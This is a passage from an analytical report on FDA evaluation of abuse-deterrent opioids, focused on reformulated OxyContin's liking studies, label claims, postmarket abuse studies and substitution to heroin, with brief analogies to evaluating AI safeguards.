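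Injection studies have a further limitation because subjects don't receive the tablet itself. Its inactive ingredients may be unsafe to inject, so FDA tells researchers to prepare a solution from approved injectable products where these exist. Researchers base the amounts of opioid and any antagonist in the solution on the results of laboratory extraction tests. The subjects' ratings can therefore show how well the antagonist blunts the high at that dose, but not whether the chemists missed an easier way to extract the drug.

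Turk, O'Connor and colleagues (2012) proposed ways to fill some of these gaps in *Research design considerations for clinical studies of abuse-deterrent opioid analgesics*. Their recommendations came out of a 2009 meeting of academics, drug companies, patient groups and government agencies, and several co-authors worked for the FDA. They concluded that favourable liking data are "not sufficient" to show that a product deters abuse, and recommended testing it in several populations, including patients in pain. They discuss experiments in which subjects choose between two drugs, or between a drug and money. They also want experienced users to try to defeat the product under observation, while researchers record how long it takes, how many steps it involves and how good the result is. Unlike a chemist's extraction test or a liking study, this tests the protection against the people it is meant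 to stop. Companies usually keep the results private.

Researchers can also measure abuse itself in a randomized trial, before or after a product goes on sale. Turk and colleagues describe one that compared the opioid tramadol with ordinary anti-inflammatory drugs and with hydrocodone in more than 11,000 chronic pain patients. Interviewers questioned the patients nine times over a year and scored them for signs of abuse or dependence. The rates were 2.7 percent for tramadol, 2.5 percent for the anti-inflammatories and 4.9 percent for hydrocodone. Unlike a liking study, the trial gave patients time to develop a habit. But doctors could change a patient's drug during the trial, which weakens the comparison, and a trial of that size costs far more than one with 30 volunteers.

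### Whether liking predicts abuse

Liking scores lack a good record of predicting what people do. FDA's 2015 guidance lists the link between liking studies and abuse in the community among the subjects that need more research. Three years earlier, Turk and colleagues wrote that the studies' power to predict abuse "has not been systematically examined". *Designing Opioids That Deter Abuse* points out that nobody knows how much a 20 percent drop in liking would reduce abuse. The drop in OTR 1018, measured against powder, was close to 20 percent.

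Zhao and colleagues at FDA did establish the earlier link, between blood levels and liking. Across their 11 trials, the amount of opioid in the blood during the first three or four hours was the best predictor of peak liking and of willingness to take the drug again. Adding the route or formulation did not significantly improve the prediction of whether a subject would score 65 or more. They left out products containing an antagonist, and all the trials involved swallowing or snorting. The finding supports FDA's advice to compare early exposure, alongside laboratory tests, when judging generic copies. It does not show whether early exposure predicts abuse outside the clinic, because the outcome they were predicting was liking.

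The most direct test is *Positive subjective measures in abuse liability studies and real-world nonmedical use*, which compared drugs' published liking scores with the share of Americans who reported in a 2010 national survey ever using each drug non-medically. It adjusted for how often doctors prescribed the drug, whether it was an opioid and how strictly the law controlled it. Drugs that scored five points lower on overall liking had a lifetime rate of non-medical use 0.25 percentage points lower, a statistically significant difference, against an average rate of about 2.2 percent. For liking "at this moment", which FDA uses as its primary measure, the difference was 0.10 percentage points with a standard error of 0.12, so it could easily have been due to chance.

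This somewhat supports the idea that people abuse drugs they like, and it is a reason to take the overall score more seriously than FDA's guidance does. But it is poor evidence about reformulated tablets, because the analysis compared different drugs, which differ in reputation, price and years on the market as well as in how pleasant they are. Lifetime use also includes everyone who tried a drug decades ago, so it would barely change in the years after a company reformulated a tablet.

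In at least one case, a deterrent seems to have reduced liking but not use. Buprenorphine, an opioid used to treat addiction, is also sold in combination with naloxone, which is added to discourage injection. Turk and colleagues cite Finnish research in which people who injected drugs liked the combination less than plain buprenorphine, and its street price was half as high. They also cite a Malaysian case series suggesting that the combination may have been associated with more injected doses and more needle sharing. A case series can't show that the naloxone was responsible, and the two countries had different drug markets. But a liking study would have detected only the lower liking reported in Finland, not any increase in injection or needle sharing.

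## What the label may claim

FDA uses "label" to mean the prescribing information it approves for doctors. Claims about deterrence appear in the label's section on drug abuse and dependence. Until there are data from actual use, FDA allows a company only to predict that its drug will deter abuse, because a drop in liking is weak evidence of a drop in abuse.

### From evidence to wording

In its 2015 guidance, FDA gave companies sample sentences for different combinations of evidence. The table shortens them.

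| Evidence | Finding | Permitted claim | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | Testers cannot get the drug into a small, injectable volume of liquid | "Expected to deter" injection | Abuse by swallowing and snorting is still possible |
| Categories 1 and 2 | Slow release survives crushing and dissolving | "Expected to deter" abuse by swallowing, snorting and injection | People can still abuse intact tablets by swallowing them |
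| Categories 2 and 3 | Crushing releases an antagonist, and users like the drug less | "Expected to deter" abuse by the same three routes | Abuse by all three is still possible |
| Premarket studies plus Category 4 | Abuse fell after the product went on sale | The data "demonstrated a reduction" in abuse | Snorting and injection are still possible, and swallowing intact tablets is not deterred |

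FDA chose the word "expected" because it had limited data connecting premarket results with what happened after launch. It also wants every premarket claim to be followed by a warning that laboratory and clinical studies may not fully predict abuse. The label also has to name the routes of abuse that the product is meant to deter.

An accurate claim that a drug deters one route of abuse can matter little if most people abuse the drug by another route. People who abuse immediate-release tablets that combine an opioid with acetaminophen mostly swallow them, so FDA warned that making such a tablet hard to snort might not meaningfully reduce abuse.

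The claim that abuse fell is much harder to justify. FDA's sample wording compares abuse, overdose and death with their levels when only unprotected versions of the same opioid were on sale, and attributes the reduction to the formulation. A company therefore has to show that abuse fell and that the new formulation caused the drop. FDA will consider supporting information such as street prices, and judges each proposed label statement on the data.

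An AI developer whose red-teamers fail to break a safeguard is in much the same position as a company with only Category 1 data. The developer has reason to expect less misuse, but no evidence yet that misuse has fallen.

### OxyContin's 2013 label, route by route

The reformulated OxyContin went on sale in 2010 with nothing on its label about deterrence. Purdue applied to add a description in September 2012, and FDA approved it on 16 April 2013. It treats each route differently:

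- For injection, the tablet has properties "expected to make abuse via injection difficult". This rests on laboratory tests alone.
- For snorting, it has properties "expected to reduce abuse via the intranasal route". This rests on the liking study OTR 1018, with support from the laboratory.
- For swallowing, there is no claim. The label warns that people may take too many intact tablets, or crush and chew them, and that crushing or chewing raises the risk of a fatal overdose.
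- Smoking does not come up.

The claim about injection concerns difficulty, which a laboratory can measure. The claim about snorting is bolder because it is a prediction about behavior, yet it rests on a study with mixed results. The label reports those results, including how many subjects had no reduction in liking, so a doctor who reads the whole section learns much more than one who reads only the summary.

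Purdue had also submitted early data on abuse after the launch. According to Pink Sheet's *OxyContin's Abuse-Deterrent Claims Strong, But Stronger Claims Possible*, FDA reviewed these data, but only the laboratory and liking studies were included in the label. The label section ended with a note that epidemiological data, "when available", might provide further information, and that FDA might then update the wording.

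### Whether FDA has revised the claim

FDA has reserved the right to revise a label if studies after launch fail to confirm that abuse fell, if they show users moving to a more dangerous route, such as from snorting to injection, or if users learn to defeat the product so thoroughly that it no longer meaningfully deters them. In each case FDA wrote only that it "may" act, and it set no deadline for a review or threshold for withdrawing a claim. The Opana ER case did not test this power, because FDA had refused Endo a deterrent claim.

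Purdue once applied for a claim of "real-world" abuse prevention for OxyContin, then withdrew the application. More than four years later it submitted the full set of required studies, as Pink Sheet's *'Real World' Opioid Abuse Data On OxyContin Again Under Review* reported. FDA took those studies to its advisers in September 2020 but did not ask them to vote on the label, according to Pink Sheet's *OxyContin Reformulation Reduced Abuse Via Non-Oral Routes But Not Overall Abuse*. Most of the advisers accepted that snorting and injection had fallen, but not that overall abuse or overdose had. FDA therefore had grounds to strengthen the label's claims about those two routes and to add that the tablet had not been shown to prevent overdoses.

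It did neither. The current label, Knoa Pharma's *OXYCONTIN (oxycodone hydrochloride) extended-release tablets* (2026), took effect in May 2026 and repeats the 2013 claims almost word for word. It still refers to epidemiological data "when available", more than five years after FDA's advisers spent two days discussing such data. A doctor who relied on the label would not know that the studies exist. This seems inconsistent with FDA's own guidance that labels should include the results of relevant completed postmarket studies.

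The warnings around the claims have changed. Unlike the 2013 additions, the 2026 label mentions cases of a disorder involving low platelets and anemia in people who injected the drug, so some people evidently inject it despite the difficulty.

In July 2025, FDA also ordered changes to opioid painkiller labels that were unrelated to deterrence. FDA (2025) based them on two studies of patients who took opioids long term. In the first, roughly 1 to 6 percent of patients newly met the criteria for addiction within a year, and about 9 percent newly met those for abuse. In the second, between about 1.5 and 4 percent had a fatal or non-fatal overdose within five years. Companies had to add these findings to the labels, put more emphasis on the danger of high doses, and delete the phrase "extended treatment period", which readers might take to mean that long-term use was known to be safe and effective.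 In its announcement, FDA also criticized the approval of the original OxyContin without data supporting long-term use in many of the patients who later received it.

The 2026 OxyContin label contains some of the warnings that FDA ordered in 2025, including one about opioids and the esophagus. So FDA and the company revised the label recently but did not change its deterrence claims.

### What the claim was worth

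In April 2013, Purdue gained two kinds of protection from competitors, one of which was a period of exclusivity. Federal law grants three years for a label change that depends on new human studies, unless those studies only measure how much drug reaches the blood. OTR 1018 qualified because FDA had no other data to support the addition about snorting. Until 16 April 2016, competitors could not rely on Purdue's study to get the same change approved for their own products.

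This exclusivity covered only the information about snorting. It did not cover the claim about injection, which came from laboratory work, or the tablet itself, which FDA had approved on 5 April 2010, three days before the last subject finished the study. A company can thus earn exclusivity by running a liking study but not by running a more thorough extraction study, even where the extraction study is better evidence about the route in question.

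The other protection was probably worth far more. On the day it approved the new label, FDA decided that original OxyContin was no longer a suitable reference product, meaning a drug that generic makers may copy. Purdue's patent on the original expired that same day. The decision kept companies such as Teva and Impax from copying the older version, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Healthcare Packaging. OxyContin made up nearly a third of the US prescription opioid market in 2013, presumably by revenue, according to *Reformulated OxyContin Fails to Show Less Abuse 10 Years After FDA Approval* (2021), an article in Worst Pills, Best Pills, a newsletter from the consumer group Public Citizen.

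There is a good public health argument for blocking the copies. Generic versions of the old tablet would have put an easily crushed product back in pharmacies, probably at a lower price, and anyone who disliked the new tablet could have switched back. Rewards also give companies a reason to pay for testing and for the reformulation that FDA had encouraged. If anything, the rewards were too small for most companies. Pink Sheet's *OxyContin Abuse-Deterrent Postmarketing Data Are In. Now What?* reported that most of the opioids that received deterrent labels after OxyContin never launched, or were withdrawn because they were not worth selling.

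One objection is that Purdue's exclusivity began and ended before FDA's advisers saw the final studies, so the company would have received the same three years even if abuse had not fallen at all. According to Worst Pills, Best Pills, at least two physicians at the 2020 meeting also urged FDA to drop the abuse-deterrent designation from labels because they considered it confusing and tied to deceptive promotion.

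The decision on generics is easier to defend than the decision on exclusivity. To keep the old tablet off the market, FDA needed only good evidence that it was easier to abuse than its replacement, and the laboratory tests provided that evidence. Exclusivity rewarded Purdue for a prediction about what users would do. If some of the exclusivity had depended on confirming that prediction, Purdue would have had a stronger reason to produce convincing studies quickly.

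### How prescribers understand the term

The careful wording of these claims matters only if doctors understand it, and many seem to rely on the name alone. In a Johns Hopkins survey, nearly half of the primary care doctors who responded thought that abuse-deterrent pills were less addictive than ordinary ones, but the two are equally addictive (Medical Xpress, 2015). A third did not know that swallowing pills whole was the most common form of abuse. The study's leader, G. Caleb Alexander, warned that doctors and patients might see the pills as "safe in one form and dangerous in another".

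FDA found similar confusion five years later. Its briefing document for the 2020 meeting included a survey of 320 health professionals who had recently prescribed opioids to at least five people. Worst Pills, Best Pills reported that nearly half wrongly believed the products were less addictive or had been proven to reduce abuse by swallowing. Only a third knew that the products had the same potential for addiction as other opioids. FDA also funded a survey of 2,000 prescribers in late 2019 that asked five factual questions about the products. Between 9 and 55 percent answered each question correctly, although very few of those invited took part.

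These surveys do not show that the misunderstanding changed what doctors prescribed, but it easily could have. A doctor who thinks a tablet is less addictive may prescribe it more readily or for longer, and a patient who never crushes a tablet can still become addicted while taking it exactly as directed. When FDA's advisers considered an oxycodone product from Mallinckrodt in 2018, they already feared that people would wrongly think it was safe, according to Pink Sheet. At the 2020 meeting, the pain and addiction specialist Michael Sprintz said such products might give physicians "a false sense of security", the medical news site MDedge reported.

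Some members of the 2020 panel wanted to replace "abuse deterrent" with "crush resistant", partly because they found the existing term stigmatizing. NCHR had recommended the same change to FDA for tablets that are hard to crush, and suggested that the existing term might do more harm than good. "Crush resistant" describes a property that testers can check before launch, and implies nothing about addiction or how users will respond. It would not suit a capsule that relies on a sealed antagonist, because such a capsule may crush easily.

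In a 2020 notice, FDA cited concerns that health care providers misunderstood both the terminology and what the products can do. According to OMB.report's *Health Care Providers Understanding of Opioid Analgesic Abuse-Deterrent Formulations*, FDA planned focus groups, then a survey, then an experiment comparing "abuse-deterrent formulation" with three alternative terms to see which prescribers understood most accurately. The 2026 OxyContin label still uses "abuse-deterrent".

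### A small share of prescriptions

Few patients received abuse-deterrent opioids. US opioid prescriptions peaked at 260 million in 2012 and had fallen 41 percent by 2019, according to figures that the 2020 panel heard and MDedge reported. Abuse-deterrent products made up 2 percent of the 2019 total, or about 3 million prescriptions. OxyContin had been the most widely sold of these products.

With such low sales, even a tablet that worked perfectly could have had little effect on national abuse, because nearly all the opioids that pharmacies dispensed were other products. The low sales also undermined FDA's plan to raise standards with each new product, because a company has little reason to develop a better deterrent when its competitors are withdrawing theirs.

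## Measuring abuse after OxyContin was reformulated

Low sales make it hard to tell whether most abuse-deterrent opioids have reduced abuse, but OxyContin is the exception. Purdue replaced the whole product in August 2010 and kept the name, so researchers could compare abuse of the same brand before and after. By December, the new tablet accounted for 91 percent of prescriptions filled for brand-name extended-release oxycodone, according to *Evaluating the effectiveness of reformulated extended-release oxycodone with abuse-deterrent properties* (2023), which reports one of the studies that FDA required.

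### What Category 4 asks for

Category 4 studies have to show that abuse fell after launch and that the tablet's design caused the fall. In its standard wording for these requirements, FDA looks for a "significant and meaningful decrease" in misuse and abuse, and in the resulting addiction, overdose and death.

Testing whether the new tablet reduced abuse takes several measurements. Researchers need the rate of abuse by each route, because a tablet that reduces snorting might increase injection. They also need the rate for all routes combined, because people who stop snorting a drug may swallow more of it. A baseline from before the launch shows whether abuse was already rising or falling. Opioids that were not reformulated serve as comparators, giving some idea of what would have happened to OxyContin without the new tablet. FDA wants several comparators, agreed in advance, because no other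 opioid matches OxyContin in price, strength and popularity.

These evaluations work only if enough people use the product. In another standard letter, FDA splits the work into two successive studies because it can't be sure a new product will sell well enough to evaluate. By 2019, no company had completed the required studies for any opioid with a deterrent label, according to slides from the annual meeting of RADARS System (2019), a network that tracks prescription drug abuse. FDA has called this kind of evaluation "a new area of inquiry".

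### Rates per person and per tablet

Nobody knows how many Americans abuse OxyContin or might do so, which means researchers have to divide the number of abuse reports by something they can count. FDA's 2015 guidance recommends two rates, one per person and one based on the amount of the drug that pharmacies dispense. The two can give opposite answers. Take an invented region of one million people:

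| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of abuse | 100 | 80 | −20% |
| Tablets dispensed | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | −50% |
| Reports per 100,000 people | 10 | 8 | −20% |
| Reports per 100,000 tablets | 10 | 16 | +60% |

Whether the new tablet worked depends on why dispensing halved. If doctors became more cautious, their caution may explain the whole fall in reports, and each tablet still dispensed is more likely to be abused than before. But people who used to abuse the drug may have stopped seeking prescriptions because they disliked the new tablet. In that case, the drop in dispensing is part of the deterrent effect, and dividing reports by tablets dispensed hides that part. An AI developer faces a similar choice between counting misuse per user and per conversation.

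The choice of denominator made a large difference to some early OxyContin results. Dart (2013), in *Abuse Deterrent Formulations of Prescription Opioid Analgesics*, compared calls to poison centres about intentional abuse before and after the reformulation. Calls about OxyContin fell by 42 percent relative to the population, but by only 30 percent relative to the number of patients filling prescriptions for it. Calls about other opioids fell by 2 percent and 13 percent on the same measures. Relative to other opioids, OxyContin calls therefore fell by about 41 percent per person and 19 percent per patient. The number of patients filling OxyContin prescriptions had dropped by 15 percent. Dart had predicted this drop, expecting people to lose interest in obtaining the drug to sell or abuse.

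Comparing two routes for the same drug avoids this problem because both rates have the same denominator, which cancels out. In Dart's data, calls about snorting, injecting and other non-oral abuse fell by 54 percent per person, and calls about swallowing fell by 35 percent. Per patient, they fell by 45 and 23 percent. On either measure, calls about non-oral abuse ended up about 29 percent lower than if they had fallen only as much as calls about swallowing.

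Abuse by swallowing also fell, although Purdue did not design the new tablet to prevent it. Some people may have been crushing the tablets before swallowing them, which the new version would have made harder, but something else was probably reducing OxyContin abuse as well.

### The four required studies

Purdue eventually ran four studies to meet FDA's requirements. Most of the figures in the table come from MDedge. The last column gives FDA's conclusions as Wolfe (2020) presented them to the agency's advisers on behalf of Public Citizen, in *Reformulated Oxycontin Creating Public Health Problems*.

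| Study | Size | Main result for OxyContin | FDA's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments at treatment centres | 66,897 assessments | Snorting and injecting fell 52% at first, 31% on average | Non-oral abuse fell, but the evidence on overall abuse was not compelling |
| Calls to poison centres | 308,465 calls | Calls about intentional exposure fell by up to 28% | The decline may reflect wider trends |
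| People entering treatment programmes | 63,528 people | Abuse fell by up to 27% against comparators | Mixed, and not compelling |
| Insurance claims | 297,836 OxyContin patients and 659,673 on comparators | No overall effect on overdoses | No demonstrated reduction in overdose risk |

The treatment-centre study produced the best evidence in Purdue's favour. Adults being assessed for substance problems completed a computer questionnaire, which included photographs of the tablets, about which drugs they had abused in the past 30 days and by which routes. Researchers compared the two years up to June 2010 with the four years from January 2011, leaving out the six months in which the new tablet was replacing the old one. To keep the sample consistent, they used only the 34 sites, in ten states, that had contributed assessments in every quarter.

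The 52 percent is the fall in OxyContin abuse from the last quarter of the fitted trend before the reformulation to the first quarter after it, not a fall relative to comparators, as MDedge described it. *Evaluating the effectiveness of reformulated extended-release oxycodone with abuse-deterrent properties* gives the average fall over the full follow-up as 31 percent (95 percent confidence interval about 10 to 47 percent). Since the initial fall was larger than the average, either abuse had been rising just before the reformulation or some of it returned later.

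The average fall is about the same when measured per tablet dispensed, at 29 percent. The timing also suggests that the new tablet caused the fall. Non-oral abuse of OxyContin fell as soon as the new version had replaced the old, whereas abuse of extended-release morphine did not start falling until 2012, and abuse of a mixed group of other strong opioids rose. Purdue paid for the study and employed one of its authors at the time. Worst Pills, Best Pills reported that FDA's reviewers nonetheless called the evidence on non-oral abuse "fairly compelling", although mainly for people with advanced substance use disorders.

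They found the evidence on overall abuse less convincing. *Reformulated OxyContin's benefit against abuse remains unclear a decade later* (Edney, 2020) reports that FDA staff found abuse by swallowing had increased slightly. A modest increase in a common form of abuse can offset a large decrease in a rarer one.

The poison-centre study was much larger, but FDA still could not tell whether the new tablet or a general decline in opioid abuse had reduced the calls. This was the study's main problem, and a larger sample could not fix it, because sample size reduces random error but does not separate two causes that act at the same time. The study of people entering methadone clinics and other treatment programmes did not record how they took the drug, so it would have shown no change if half the people who snorted OxyContin had switched to swallowing it.

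### Whether overdoses fell

Beachler, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of the Effect of the OxyContin Reformulation*, published the insurance study. They linked three insurance databases to national death records and followed patients from July 2008 to September 2015. The comparators were extended-release morphine, fentanyl patches and methadone. Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in another:

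ratio = (comparator overdose rate after ÷ before) / (OxyContin overdose rate after ÷ before)

A ratio above 1 favours OxyContin. For example, if the comparator's rate stayed the same and OxyContin's fell by 10 percent, the ratio would be 1 / 0.9, or 1.11. Ratios adjusted for differences between patients ranged from 0.90 to 1.05 for people on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, and from 1.10 to 1.22 for people with commercial insurance. Beachler and colleagues concluded that they had detected no overall effect.

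The results looked better for patients who were taking no other opioid. Among those with commercial insurance, the ratios rose to between 1.64 and 1.85, equivalent to a 39 to 46 percent fall in overdoses relative to the comparators. For similar patients on Medicaid, the ratios were only 1.06 to 1.30. The benefit could be real, but because it was large in one subgroup and small or absent elsewhere, it is weak evidence for a general claim that the tablet prevents overdoses.

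The study also missed many of the people the tablet was meant to deter. It followed patients who got opioids from a pharmacy through insurance, so it did not cover people who bought OxyContin from a dealer and crushed it. Its finding that no effect was shown therefore applies only to insured patients.

Purdue had earlier funded a study, also at FDA's request, that would have covered more of them. In *Protocol*, Janoff, Perrin and colleagues (2016) planned to count overdoses among about 7.5 million members of two Kaiser Permanente health plans, whether or not they had an opioid prescription. The researchers would check medical charts to identify the drugs involved, and interview survivors and the relatives of people who had died. This might have shown whether people who abused OxyContin had switched to heroin. The design was not among the four that FDA's advisers reviewed in 2020.

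### What else changed after 2010

Purdue introduced the new tablet as governments and doctors were starting to respond to the opioid crisis. Police and regulators were closing "pill mills", clinics that handed out opioid prescriptions with little medical justification. More treatment centres were opening, and within two years overall opioid prescribing had begun to fall. Any of these changes could have reduced OxyContin abuse even if Purdue had kept the old tablet.

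Comparator drugs can correct for such trends only if the trends affect every drug about equally. If pill mills dealt mostly in oxycodone, closing them would reduce abuse of OxyContin more than abuse of morphine, and the difference would look like an effect of the reformulation.

Patients and doctors were also choosing between products. The advisers thought some doctors might have put only their riskier patients on the new OxyContin, which would make it look worse. Some patients might also have switched to immediate-release oxycodone. If they were the patients most inclined to abuse their tablets, OxyContin would look better even with no reduction in overall abuse.

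Such moves also affect the comparators, which are meant to show what would have happened without the new tablet. When someone gives up OxyContin for another opioid, abuse of that opioid rises, so the new tablet seems to have reduced abuse by more than it did. This may have happened in the treatment-centre study, where the group of strong opioids whose abuse rose included immediate-release oxycodone.

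### Ten years from launch to review

FDA required a study of actual abuse when it approved the tablet in 2010, but its advisers did not discuss any results in public until September 2020. Brillient Corporation's *External Review of FDA Regulation of Opioid Analgesics* (2023), which FDA commissioned, explains some of the delay. Purdue applied for a stronger label in October 2014, and FDA scheduled a meeting of its advisers on the application for July 2015. After receiving the briefing materials that June, Purdue withdrew the application. FDA then cancelled the meeting, so neither the studies nor FDA's assessment of them was discussed publicly.

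FDA issued new requirements in March 2016, and Purdue submitted the last of the four studies in September 2019. The treatment-centre data ended in December 2014 and the overdose data in September 2015. Setting requirements, analysing the data and reviewing the results took up most of the second half of the decade. AI developers replace their models far more often than drugmakers replace tablets, so evidence that took this long to produce would usually describe a model that few people still used.

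Jon Zibbell, one of the advisers, voted against Purdue on non-oral abuse and was disappointed that there was so little evidence. "We had a bunch of years for this," he told the meeting, according to MDedge.

### The votes, and what "meaningful" meant

FDA asked the 28 voting members whether the new tablet had "meaningfully reduced" abuse of OxyContin by at least one non-oral route, and they voted 20 to 7 that it had, with one abstention. Only two thought it had meaningfully reduced overall abuse of OxyContin, and only one thought it had meaningfully reduced the risk of opioid overdose.

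Most of the 20 members who voted yes cited the treatment-centre study, but few rated the evidence as better than moderate. The committee's chair, Sonia Hernandez-Diaz, noted that the general decline in opioid use might account for some of the reduction.

The members also never agreed on how large a reduction counted as meaningful. Pink Sheet reported that some asked FDA to clarify the term. A 30 percent fall in snorting and injecting might be meaningful if it prevented infections and overdoses, but much less so if most of the people who stopped switched to another drug. Category 4 had no equivalent of δ∗, the threshold that companies set before a drug-liking trial, so the members had to decide what counted as success after seeing the results.

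Addiction was even harder to measure. FDA's original requirement named it as an outcome, but three of the four studies measured abuse and the fourth measured overdoses, so none could show whether fewer people became addicted.

### Purdue's case and its critics

Purdue's best argument is that snorting and injecting, which the tablet was designed to resist, both appear to have fallen. *Evaluating the effectiveness* also argues that several imperfect studies are more convincing together when their weaknesses are unrelated and their results agree. Evidence from outside the four studies also supported Purdue's case. Dart had found in 2013 that police reports of OxyContin entering the illegal market fell by 60 percent per person, compared with 4 percent for other opioids, and that the new tablet's median street price was 37 percent below the old one's. Drugmakers subscribed to Dart's network but,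 by his account, had no control over its analysis. He spoke during Purdue's part of the 2020 meeting, according to the agenda in FDA's *Joint Meeting of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2020).

Purdue's researchers reasonably said that changing one tablet could not be expected to reduce opioid abuse in general. But the question that Purdue lost by 26 votes to 2 was about overall abuse of OxyContin itself, and FDA's requirement also covered overdose and death.

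Wolfe told the advisers that the wait for these results was inexcusable and asked whether deterrent opioids did more good than harm. He cited research suggesting that users had turned to other drugs. The advisers thought some users had probably moved to heroin but accepted that this would be hard to prove.

Other critics have questioned Purdue's motives. DiMario, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition*, analysed more than 80 internal documents made public through litigation. They concluded that Purdue first proposed a deterrent OxyContin to protect its patents against generic competition, and slowed the work until 2009 after winning a patent case in 2006. That slowdown is hard to reconcile with Purdue's first application to FDA in November 2007. A company can also make an effective tablet for commercial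 reasons. The documents are a better reason to want independent studies than to doubt the tablet, because Purdue was responsible for producing the evidence and stood to gain from a good result.

### What users wrote online

Treatment centres and poison centres record abuse only after someone seeks help. Internet forums showed much earlier how users reacted to the new tablet. For *Monitoring of Internet Forums to Evaluate Reactions* (2014), McNaughton, Coplan and colleagues collected 6.9 million posts from January 2008 to September 2013 on seven forums about recreational drug use. Some of its authors worked for Purdue.

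Researchers searched user forums for methods of defeating the new tablet and found 37, of which users described 32 as workable at least once. Twenty-four of the 37, about two-thirds, appeared between the launch on 9 August 2010 and the end of September, years before any of the required studies could produce results. Only three new ones appeared in the following quarter, and few after that. If FDA or Purdue had followed the forums that closely, their chemists could have checked each new method against the laboratory tests and found what the testers had missed.

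The slowdown may have occurred because users ran out of promising ideas, or because they found a few methods that were good enough and stopped looking. Most posts about methods concerned just 12 of the 37.

Of the 5,677 posts about the new tablet, 498 reported a successful manipulation. The researchers counted 260 posts that mentioned swallowing the result, 128 that mentioned snorting and 41 that mentioned injecting. These counts are not a reliable measure of how many people use a method, because thousands of people can learn it from one post, and someone who already has a method that works has little reason to write about it. The researchers nevertheless found the numbers reassuringly low. Discussion of methods increased slightly in early 2012, when the reformulated Opana ER came out and users wondered whether what they had learned from OxyContin would work on it.

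Coders also sorted a sample of forum posts by whether they encouraged or discouraged abuse. Before the reformulation, a post about OxyContin was 1.91 times as likely to encourage abuse as to discourage it; for the new tablet, the ratio was 0.81. Over the same period, the ratio rose from 1.24 to 2.06 for Vicodin, a hydrocodone product, and from 2.38 to 5.01 for Dilaudid, a brand of hydromorphone. Those increases came mainly from a drop in discouraging posts, so they don't show that OxyContin users were moving to either drug.

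## Substitution to heroin and other drugs

Someone who switches from OxyContin to heroin no longer appears in any count of OxyContin abuse, even though they are now in more danger. A tablet can therefore pass a test of its own abuse while the total harm from drugs rises. Economists found strong evidence of such switching by comparing states where OxyContin abuse was common with states where it was rare. That evidence was already available in 2020, when FDA's advisers thought switching would be hard to prove.

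### The break-even rule

Suppose N people abuse a drug and each suffers one unit of harm a year. A new tablet deters a fraction d of them. Of those deterred, a share s switches to an alternative that is r times as harmful, and the rest stop abusing drugs.

- Harm before the new tablet: N
- Harm afterwards: N(1 − d) + N × d × s × r
- Change in harm: N × d × (s × r − 1)

Harm falls only when s × r is below 1, where s is the share of deterred users who switch to the alternative drug and r is how many times as harmful that drug is as the original. If the alternative is twice as harmful, the tablet reduces harm only if fewer than half of deterred users switch. If it is ten times as harmful, the limit is a tenth.

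Take 100 users and an alternative five times as harmful:

| What users do | People | Harm per person | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with the new tablet | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Stop | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| All | 100 | | 130 |

A study that measured only abuse of the tablet would show a 70 percent fall, and half of the original users have stopped altogether. But 20 of the 70 deterred users have switched, so s is 0.29, s × r is 1.43, and total harm has risen from 100 to 130.

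The fraction d affects only the size of the change in harm. When s × r is above 1, a tablet that deters more people causes more harm. If this tablet had deterred all 100 users, with the same share switching, harm would have reached 143.

Real users have several alternatives, so s × r must be calculated for each one and the results added. The rule also assumes that people who keep using the tablet are no worse off, which was not true of those who began injecting Opana ER. It counts only people who were already using the drug, although a growing heroin market can attract others. A developer that measures misuse of only its own AI model will likewise miss substitution.

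*How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018) allows a rough estimate of r for deaths. It puts the yearly risk of a fatal overdose at about 0.15 percent for recreational painkiller users and 0.5 percent for heroin users. That makes heroin 3.3 times as deadly, so the new OxyContin would have reduced deaths only if fewer than 30 percent of the people it deterred moved to heroin.

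The true r for these users may have been lower, because the 0.15 percent is an average that includes people who took a pill or two at a party, and someone who regularly crushed OxyContin probably ran a higher risk. The value of r also changed over time. From about 2013, dealers increasingly mixed heroin with fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that Evans and colleagues describe as 50 times stronger, which made switching to heroin more dangerous than it had been in 2010.

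### What people entering treatment reported

The earliest evidence came from quarterly surveys that Theodore Cicero and colleagues gave to people entering treatment for opioid dependence from July 2009 to March 2012. After the reformulation, the percentage of patients using OxyContin fell and the percentage using heroin rose (summarised in Gordon, Bertholet and colleagues, 2013, *2013 Update in addiction medicine for the generalist*).

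In 2015 Cicero and his colleague Matthew Ellis published a survey that asked OxyContin users how they had responded to the new tablet. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) reports the answers of 153 people, though Evans and colleagues give the sample as 244. A third had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70 percent of these had chosen heroin. Most of the others had moved to different opioids, mainly other forms of oxycodone. Only 3 percent had stopped abusing drugs.

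So about 23 percent of those asked had moved to heroin. If the 3 percent is also a share of everyone asked, 36 percent gave up OxyContin, and nearly two-thirds of those who did moved to heroin, more than twice the break-even share.

But a survey of people entering treatment will exaggerate substitution, because people who moved to heroin and became more dependent had much more reason to enter treatment than people who disliked the new tablet and quit. The survey is good evidence that the switch happened and that users blamed the new tablet for it, but it can't be used to estimate s for everyone who had abused OxyContin.

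### Comparing states by earlier OxyContin use

Purdue replaced the tablet everywhere at once, so no state could serve as a control. Alpert and colleagues instead compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before the change. In a national household survey covering 2004 to 2009, the share of people who had used OxyContin non-medically in the past year ranged from 0.26 percent in Illinois to 1.15 percent in Rhode Island. If the new tablet led people to switch to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where OxyContin misuse had been most common.

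Their basic model for state i in year t is:

deaths(i,t) = a(i) + g(t) + δ(t) × M(i) + error

M(i) is the state's rate of non-medical OxyContin use before the reformulation. The term a(i) accounts for permanent differences between states, such as a large city with an old heroin trade. The term g(t) accounts for anything that affected every state equally in a given year, such as a national fall in heroin prices. With these accounted for, δ(t) gives the extra deaths in year t associated with each additional percentage point of non-medical OxyContin use before the reformulation.

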